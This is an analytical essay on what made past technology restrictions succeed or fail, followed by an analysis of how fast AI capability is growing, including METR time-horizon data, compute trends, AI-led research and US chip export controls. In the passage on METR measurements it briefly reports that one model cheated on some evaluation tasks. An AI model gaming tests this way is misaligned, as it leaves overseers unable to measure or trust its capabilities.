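Most countries seem to have kept to the ban. More than 180 have joined the convention, and no government openly says it has biological weapons. The United States, Britain, Canada and France once had programs and gave them up.

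The Biological Weapons Convention deserves only part of the credit for limiting biological weapons. Britain abandoned its program in the 1950s, and the United States ended its own three years before the convention, partly because both had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The treaty may have mattered more for countries that never started a program, by making such weapons harder to justify, but it is hard to tell how many would have wanted them.

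Counting the countries with biological weapons programs also hides how much one violator can matter. The ban has done fairly well by that count, but it probably failed for its first two decades if judged by the number of people working on the weapons, because the Soviet program was the largest in history. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end the program, but that the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

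## Which features separate the successes from the failures?

The policies that changed a technology most applied to only a few producers and had some way to detect cheating. They also required sacrifices that producers could accept as long as their rivals made them too. The Soviet biological weapons program, by contrast, grew under a treaty that had no reliable way to detect cheating.

Ready substitutes, trade penalties and visible harm all helped, but each was absent from at least one success. Policy has also sped up a trend. Subsidies and public research lowered the price of solar panels much sooner than it would otherwise have fallen, and individual countries did much of this without a treaty.

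### Ten cases compared

| Case | Quantity targeted | Producers | Chokepoint | Substitute at the start | Verification | Penalty for staying out | Visible harm | Value given up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Frontier | Five navies | Large shipyards | Partial (carriers, cruisers) | Ships hard to hide | None | No | High (military) | Size held for about 15 years |
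| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Harm per test | Three powers, then five | Nuclear material | Yes (underground tests) | Debris in the air | None | Fallout | Low | Members stopped |
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Harm per unit | A few large carmakers | Car factories | No | Official tests | Fines | Smog | Low | Over 99% less per mile |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Deployment and frontier | Few governments | None | Nuclear weapons, for some | None | None | No | Low for most | Most complied, Soviet program grew |
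| Genetic engineering pause, 1974 | Frontier | Few laboratories | None | No | None | None | No | Low | Some experiments stopped for months |
| CFCs, 1987 | Deployment | Few chemical firms | CFC factories | Partial | Air samples | Trade restrictions | Ozone hole | Low | Over 80% less in a decade |
| Encryption exports, to 2000 | Access | Hundreds of firms | None | No | None | None abroad | No | High (commercial) | Mostly abandoned |
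| All nuclear tests, 1996 | Number of tests | Five main powers | Nuclear material | Partial (simulation) | Worldwide sensors | Disapproval, some sanctions | Little by then | Low for the leaders | Ten tests since |
| Greenhouse gases (Kyoto), 1997 | Deployment and harm per unit | Everyone who burns fuel | None | Expensive | National reports | None | Gradual | High (commercial) | Perhaps 7% less in member countries |
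| Gene-synthesis screening, since 2009 | Access | Few large firms, many small | Partial | Not needed | Occasional tests | None until 2026 | No | Low | Unknown |

Some of these entries are judgment calls, especially those for the value given up. In 1983, people expected even a freeze on CFC production to multiply the price of CFCs, though giving them up looks like a small sacrifice now.

### Few producers

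The number of producers best separates the successes in the table from the failures. Whenever a policy made a large and lasting difference, a few companies or governments controlled most of the technology. Kyoto, by contrast, had to change the behavior of everyone who used coal, oil or gas, and the encryption controls had to restrict anyone who could write software.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer list of weapons, including some prohibited in ancient times. They argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several successful treaties during the Cold War, even though they were enemies, because together they held most of the military power.

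Policies can still have some effect when there are many producers. The European carbon market covers a large number of power plants and factories, and it cut emissions by a few percent. Policies can also fail when there are few producers, as with biological weapons, where only a handful of governments ever ran large programs.

Success also depends on how much damage one holdout can do. A small CFC producer could do only a little, but one careless DNA supplier may do a great deal. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes unregulated suppliers as potential "safe havens" and concludes that a multilateral approach would be ideal, though hard to agree on at present. A limit on a technology's frontier has the same problem, because a single holdout can advance the frontier.

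A chokepoint looks less essential. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the test bans didn't restrict either. Chokepoints probably matter most when some producers refuse to cooperate. Cloud seeding, which means dropping particles into clouds to make rain, has no chokepoint. The US government cut funding for it after a public outcry over its use in the Vietnam War, and by 2000 was spending barely $1 million a year on it. According to Maastricht University (2019), early results from a study by Zahar Koretsky suggest that the cut had little effect on small-scale seeding against droughts.

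### Verification and penalties

If a country gains by cheating, the others need some way to find out. Scharre and Lamberth say enough transparency is what matters, and it may come from ordinary intelligence work rather than inspectors. Battleships were too big to hide, and air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11.

Two cases seem to contradict this. Geneticists kept to their 1974 pause without any checks, and most countries appear to have kept to the biological weapons ban. Both groups had little reason to cheat, because the pause was short and most governments had never much wanted biological weapons. So a policy can work without verification if nobody important wants to break the rules, but such a policy may not change very much.

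Kyoto had decent reporting and full compliance but achieved little. Good verification doesn't help if the limits are loose or the largest emitters have no limits.

Penalties have better statistical support than most of the other features. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. The exceptions to the finding in its title were treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Some of the apparent effect of enforcement may be self-selection, since countries are more willing to accept enforcement when they already plan to comply.

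The arms treaties in the table had no formal penalty for staying out, but the threat of retaliation served a similar purpose, since a country that broke the limits could expect its rivals to do the same. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. This works among a few rivals who watch each other closely. It would not have worked for CFCs, because no country would have punished a neighbor by destroying more of its own ozone layer, so trade restrictions served as the penalty instead.

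### Substitutes and visible harm

A policy can succeed even if no finished substitute exists when it is introduced. Catalytic converters, replacements for CFCs in refrigerators and simulations of nuclear explosions became good enough only after the rules gave someone a reason to improve them. It probably helped that chemists and engineers already had a good idea of where to look.

Having a substitute isn't enough either. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, which were a far more reliable deterrent than germs, and it expanded its biological program anyway.

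Visible harm seems to help a policy get started, but it has less to do with whether the policy works. Fallout, smog and the ozone hole all helped to win support for limits. But battleships had done no visible harm to the public by 1922 beyond their cost, and the dangers that worried the geneticists were hypothetical. Airbags came slowly even though tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads every year.

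### How much producers gave up

Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, instability or indiscriminate killing it causes. They regard military value as the most important factor. They build on earlier studies by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that effective weapons are the hardest to restrict. Most of the successful bans have covered weapons that armies didn't find very useful.

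The obvious exception is the battleship, which was a navy's most important weapon in 1922. Scharre and Lamberth explain the treaty by the wish to avoid an expensive arms race. That is right, but the more general distinction is whether a technology's value depends on what rivals have. A battleship is valuable mainly because it is bigger than the enemy's, so if every navy accepts the same limit, each loses little security and saves a lot of money. By contrast, a country that burns less coal loses the energy whatever other countries do, and strong encryption protected a bank's customers regardless of what other banks used.

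How much each producer would lose if all of them accepted a limit is a better guide to whether countries will adopt it than the technology's total value, which is a poor predictor. The battleship treaty and the test bans required the leading powers to give up little, the CFC limits required fairly little, and Kyoto required a lot. The Soviet biological weapons program fits only partly. Soviet leaders might have lost little if every country had really given up such weapons, but they didn't believe the Americans had.

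Sometimes producers cannot keep a limit even if they want to. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to restrict how submarines attacked ships and how aircraft bombed cities. Scharre and Lamberth report that countries showed some restraint at first, but the rules proved impractical in combat and the restraint collapsed. They also find that simple rules, such as a complete ban on gas or on lasers designed to blind people permanently, last longer.

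### Falling costs or political will

Cheap compliance helps, but the history of CFCs suggests that politics matters too, and that governments sometimes act before compliance is cheap. Research on substitutes had stalled in the early 1980s, so a phase-out was not much cheaper in 1987 than when industry blocked the American freeze. The science and the politics had changed in between, and costs fell only after the treaty.

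Britain opposed ozone controls during the negotiations, and the European Community's countries came closer to wanting the same thing partly because the treaty existed. This complicates an explanation that the review *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* attributes to some researchers, that Europe succeeded quickly because ozone was a "benign" problem, one on which the countries involved wanted much the same thing.

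Exhaust limits followed a similar course. Congress set them without knowing the cost, and tightened them in 1990, when catalytic converters were standard equipment. The long delay to airbags is further evidence for the political explanation, if Gerard and Lave are right about its cause.

Under Kyoto, the cost of cutting emissions stayed high, and the cuts were small even though many European governments cared a great deal about the climate. Limits that are cheap to meet may also last longer. The United States repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles but kept those on pollutants it had regulated earlier, although the two sets of limits also rest on different legal grounds.

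Political will seems to explain when these policies began, and falling costs better explain how far they went. The two are hard to separate because the policies themselves often lowered costs.

### Technologies that nobody built

All ten cases concern technologies that people were already using or developing. Some of the most successful restraint may have kept technologies from ever appearing. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need further investigation.

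*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples of people abandoning or delaying a technology. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The Soviet Union canceled an early version of the internet. For centuries people in England didn't build mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

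Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget the technologies that nobody built. New weapons and broken treaties are easier to remember than canceled projects. Suppose that out of 100 possible technologies, people build 60 and deliberately give up 40. If historians notice 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second, they will know of 54 technologies that people built and 8 that people gave up. Restraint will then seem to occur 13% of the time instead of 40%. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies of how technologies disappear, criticizes a related "innovation bias" towards technologies on the rise.

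AI Impacts has a narrower collection. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three such cases that AI Impacts has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
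| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm in trials but not for delays |

The sums are enormous, but most of the money would not have gone to the people who made the decision. No company could have collected the trillions of dollars that a cooler climate might be worth. These cases are good evidence that societies sometimes pass up very valuable technologies, but weaker evidence that a company will pass up a profit of that size. The list also includes CFCs, but only among the cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

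### Were they simply bad ideas?

One objection is that most of these technologies were unprofitable or would not have worked, so nobody was resisting anything. This is a fair objection to some of Maas's examples. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Because blast damage grows more slowly than yield, it would have destroyed only about 460 times the area of a one-megaton bomb. An air force could have had 10,000 one-megaton bombs for the same total yield, so generals had a purely military reason to turn Teller's bomb down.

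Electric cars are another doubtful case. Maas says they lost to gasoline cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine. But batteries at the time stored very little energy for their weight, which seems a much simpler explanation for why people who wanted to drive long distances bought gasoline cars.

Maas accepts that some projects ended because people thought they were unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but argues that observers are too quick to assume this. Once a government has dropped a technology, it is easy to say that the technology was never viable, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had been. Some decisions to drop a technology came from political infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and a few came from real concern about risks, treaty commitments or public opinion.

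This reply works for only some cases. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, so it clearly had the ability. For a project that was planned but never built, researchers would have to show that it was feasible and that potential funders wanted to go ahead. Until they have done this for more of the 160 cases, the list shows that restraint happens more often than most people think, but not how often.

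Maas is also cautious about applying the list to AI. The technologies that countries gave up unilaterally had several features that AI lacks, such as a long and uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way.

### How much ten cases can prove

Eight features, each present or absent, can occur in 256 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The features also tend to occur together. Where there are few producers, there is usually a chokepoint and cheating is easier to notice. No case in the table combines many producers with excellent verification, strong penalties and cheap compliance, so the table can't show whether a policy would work under those conditions.

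Another problem is that the cases were chosen because they are well-known successes or failures, which leaves out ordinary attempts with middling results. Maas's list has the opposite problem to the one he describes, since it contains only cases of apparent restraint. A feature that all of those cases share might be just as common among technologies that people built.

Hindsight also affects the entries. Once a limit has succeeded, it is easy to conclude that the technology had little value, which makes "low value given up" look like a better predictor than it was at the time. Someone filling in the table in 1921 would probably have predicted that the Washington Naval Treaty would fail.

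### How policy made solar panels cheaper

Solar power is a different kind of case because governments wanted to speed up the trend. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied the fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of a panel from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012.

Kavlak and colleagues first wrote the cost as a formula of things an engineer can measure, such as the amount of silicon in each panel, the size of the factory and the panel's efficiency (the share of sunlight it turns into electricity). Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, which on its own would have cut the cost per watt by 47%. But other improvements were reducing the same costs at the same time, so adding up the effects would count some savings twice. They used logarithms to turn the multiplied effects into a sum, and attributed 23% of the fall in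 cost to efficiency. Bigger factories contributed 11% of the fall over the whole period, but 36% of the fall after 2001.

According to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, policies that created a market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, likely caused about 60% of the fall in solar power's cost. Government-funded research likely accounted for roughly another 30%.

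The 60% figure assumes that companies paid for half of the research and that their half was as productive as the government's. If private research had achieved nothing, which Kavlak and colleagues think unlikely, the share would be about a third. The figure also assumes that these policies caused all private research, factory growth and production experience. Some customers would have bought panels without subsidies, so the true effect was probably smaller. Almost $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, so the overall shares mostly describe the early period.

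*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) uses a model of competing manufacturers to estimate how much solar capacity customers would have installed without subsidies for buyers. The estimate for 2010 to 2015 is 51% less, even if the panels had been just as good. It rises to 78% less when the model includes the fact that companies would also have innovated less.

At first, China mainly subsidized solar manufacturers. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) identified 78 local subsidy policies in 43 of China's 358 city regions between 2007 and 2020. It compared these cities with others that had been on a similar path, and found that solar patents rose 64% after a subsidy began. Subsidies for production and research did more for the local industry than subsidies for installing panels. Using a model of the whole economy, the paper attributed about half of the fall in solar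 prices to the city subsidies.

Panel prices fell 91% between 2004 and 2019. If half of that fall in dollars would have happened anyway, panels would have cost about six times as much in 2019 as they did. If half is measured on a logarithmic scale, they would have cost a little over three times as much. The effect is large in both cases, but the estimate depends on the model. It also can't be added to the 60% from Kavlak and colleagues, because the periods overlap and Chinese factories grew partly by selling to subsidized customers in Europe.

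Solar panel costs fell only modestly faster after 2001. In the figures that Kavlak and colleagues use, they fell about 9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and 11% a year from 2001 to 2012. The case that policy made a big difference therefore depends on progress having been likely to slow without it. That is plausible under Wright's law, which *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still uses to forecast panel costs. But Lafond and colleagues found that only about half of the wartime fall in costs came from production experience, so solar costs would probably have kept falling somewhat even with far fewer sales.

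### Is it easier to speed a trend up than to slow it down?

Speeding up a technology is clearly easier than slowing one down in one respect, because a single country can speed it up for everyone. Gerarden estimated that German subsidies led manufacturers to improve their panels, and that 86% of the extra solar capacity from those improvements was outside Germany. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues point out that China's subsidies needed no international agreement, and estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, excluding environmental benefits. A country that slows down alone usually bears all the losses and may just lose the market to its rivals.

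Speeding up a technology is also politically easier than slowing it down. Companies lobby for subsidies and against limits, and governments don't have to monitor each other for secret improvements to solar panels, as they would if they had agreed to limit them.

Spending money on a technology often fails to improve it. American nuclear plants got more expensive despite government support, and Concorde found almost no buyers. Solar was included in this comparison because it succeeded, so the comparison has the same selection problem as the ten attempts at restraint. Subsidies can also speed up one version of a technology while holding back others. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that cheap Chinese panels undermined promising alternative designs.

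A country acting alone can slow a trend mainly when the rest of the world depends on that country. Japan protected its solar market, and after 2010 its panel prices diverged from the world average, but world prices kept falling. China now makes around 80% of the world's panels, so a Chinese limit on production could slow the fall in world prices.

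## How fast is AI capability growing, and what drives it?

The length of the software tasks that the best AI models can finish has doubled about every four months since 2023. None of the trends in the earlier cases grew nearly that fast. Even the number of nuclear tests per year took about 20 months to double in the mid-1950s.

AI progress on tasks with checkable answers had shown no slowdown by November 2026. Models are weaker at work that requires judgment, and nobody has good measurements of how fast they are improving at it. The growth in capability comes from more computing power for training, better algorithms and, increasingly, AI models that do research on AI. Computing power is the easiest of these for outsiders to see.

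### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t:

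p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, because p is one half when t = h. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and its β works out at about 0.6. On a task a tenth as long as its horizon, (t/h)^β is about 0.25, so the model's chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every 12-hour job. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff.

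### The doubling time

In January 2026 METR published new estimates after increasing its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Period | Doubling time (days) | Range (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 | Not given | 17 times |

The range in the first row comes from METR's older set of tasks, which gave almost exactly the same doubling time. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March and now puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

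These numbers depend somewhat on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and a fifth shorter on the new one, even though the two sets overlap heavily. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder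 tasks, in which case true growth is faster than measured. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so a slightly better model can have a much longer horizon. The best models were mostly in that range in 2023 and 2024, so METR's trend probably exaggerates progress in those years. This effect can't explain the growth from about an hour in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later.

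### Horizons too long to measure

By spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. It warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The range for Opus 4.6 was about as wide, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

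In June, METR could not give a reliable estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate is about 11 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results, which include much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so "a week" is very approximate.

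Progress in 2026 was still faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted an AI time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

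### Other tests and real work

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same speed-up in four measures, including METR's time horizon and Epoch's own index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch fitted several curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best explanation was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models started ahead of others and then improved two to three times as fast.

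The exception was WeirdML, a machine learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up depend mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Whether AI capability growth counts as exponential also depends on the units. Steady progress adds a fixed number of points per year on Epoch's index, but over the same period it appears as repeated doubling on METR's measure.

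Judgment is harder to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on work that models do for staff at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's trend for the same models were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

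The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. Some of the work may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth of it was, no model could have succeeded 80% of the time. But if the gap is widening, AI capability is growing more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. The four-month doubling time is therefore well supported for checkable software tasks, but not for work in general.

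### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data are also consistent with a plateau. It fits an S-curve to the data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, falls on June 6, 2025.

Later results have ruled out that curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best horizon at that point, in June 2025, was about two hours, so the ceiling should have been about four hours. Less than a year later, the low end of the range for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours. METR's change of tasks raised some estimates, but by about 50% at most.

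The curve probably failed because Ge and colleagues measured errors in time rather than in the logarithm of time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds, so a fit could be wrong about it by a factor of ten and barely add to the total error. A handful of recent models therefore determined the shape of the curve. METR rejects logistic fits because growth hasn't slowed yet.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an AI system's basic ability by the gains from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. In this forecast, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's older trend, a doubling every seven months, until about July 2026 and then flattens.

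That trend implied a horizon of very roughly 10 hours in mid-2026. Reasoning could at most double from its turning point, so the ceiling should be about 20 hours, or half a working week. This is also evidence against the second model, though less decisive, because METR's November figures rely on estimated human times.

Ge and colleagues present both curves as plausible alternatives, not firm forecasts, and part of their argument still holds. AI progress may consist of several S-curves in a row, as Moore's law did. Improvements in reasoning drove progress as gains in basic ability slowed, but nothing guarantees that another breakthrough will come in time.

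### Money and chips

Researchers often combine the main drivers into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two terms together give training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much performance developers get from each calculation. The growth figures below for these three are Epoch AI's estimates from 2023 and 2024, so recent growth may differ.

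| Driver | Growth | Who controls it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a leading training run | 2.4 times a year | A few large companies | Data centers, company accounts |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.4 times a year | A few chip companies | Chips on sale |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times a year | Researchers in many places | Published papers |
| AI doing AI research | Under 1% to 26% of Anthropic's work in six months | A few AI companies | What the companies disclose |

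Higher spending and better chips together multiply training compute by about 3.4 each year, and longer training runs have added to that. Better algorithms bring the growth in effective compute to about 9.4 times a year, a doubling every 113 days. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 46% of this growth, spending for 39% and chips for 15%.

If spending on training stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 3.9 a year, doubling about every 185 days. Growth would probably slow more than this, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Spending can't keep growing at its current rate for long, because a training run that costs $1 billion would cost $1 trillion after eight years.

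Chip production is the most concentrated driver of AI progress. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, which is why American export controls focus on this supply chain. Large data centers are hard to hide because they take up a lot of land and power. But outsiders can't tell from a building what its computers are doing, and they often have to guess how much computing power went into a finished model. For example, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred that Mythos was about five times larger because its price was about five times higher than before.

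### Better algorithms

The 2.8-fold figure means that the computing power needed to reach the same performance halves every eight months. The plausible range for that halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

The effects of better algorithms and more computing power are hard to separate. When reasoning models arrived, companies also did much more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question. Some of the resulting speed-up may be temporary. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase in reinforcement learning compute without buying any chips, but it can do this only once.

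Algorithms are the least concentrated driver, because a good idea is easy to copy once other researchers understand it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that anyone could download. Companies now keep many of their methods secret, which may slow copying but also makes it harder for governments to follow the companies' work.

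### AI models that do AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Using AI for this research could shorten the doubling time, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

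If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The two figures are compatible because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and some of the increase may have other causes.

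Todd suggests that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and may have caught up. He also suggests that it may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep repeating.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was one task with an easily measured result, so research as a whole may have sped up much less.

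Only a few companies have the models and computing power to do this kind of research at the frontier, and it is very hard to observe from outside. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Unreleased models also make progress harder to track. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration could look like a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, if we only look at the results of public models.

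## Has any policy slowed AI so far?

No policy has yet visibly slowed the growth of AI capabilities. American controls on chip exports have probably held back Chinese companies, but most frontier companies are American, and the controls don't limit how many chips American companies can buy. US release rules have kept a few models from customers for a few weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model, and forecasters expect this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

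Most of these measures were not attempts to slow the frontier in the first place.

| Measure | Main quantity affected |
|---|---|
| US chip export controls, since 2022 | Access to chips in China |
| US release rules, 2026 | Access to finished models |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Capability frontier |
| A Chinese company's removal of hacking material from training data, 2026 | Harm per unit |
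| Local votes against data centers, 2026 | Deployment of computing power |

### Controls on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 companies have needed a US license to sell China the most powerful AI chips or much of the equipment for making them. The first rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon sold versions in China that exchanged data just slowly enough to fall outside the rule.

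A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It does only about 15% as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, but its memory is faster, which makes it useful for running trained models. Navies responded to the Washington Naval Treaty in much the same way, by building cruisers up to the limit and improving whatever the treaty didn't cover.

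The policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, and that summer it agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, for a 25% share.

Until recently, the controls also had a large gap. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could still rent one in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Data centers abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses because buyers there might pass the chips on.

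It isn't clear how long the stricter approach will last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* outlines two possibilities, that the United States enforces the controls strictly or that it trades them away in negotiations with China, and describes something in between as more likely.

### How much computing power China has lost

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the export controls, but they have gone to a lot of trouble to get around them, so the controls must be hindering them to some extent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China anyway. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, that is about a million chips.

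China's own chips are a poor substitute so far. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two differences and finds that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding.

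A shortage of chips also seems to be delaying particular projects. In November 2026 Tencent said its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). An analyst at Counterpoint Research made the link to export controls.

### How far behind Chinese models are

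The best Chinese models are only months behind, despite a 25-fold gap in computing power. Computing power for leading training runs has been growing about 3.4-fold a year, so a gap that size equals about 2.6 years of growth.

The clearest figures are for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. For each major release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a combined index.

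| Open-weight model | Company | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (United States) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
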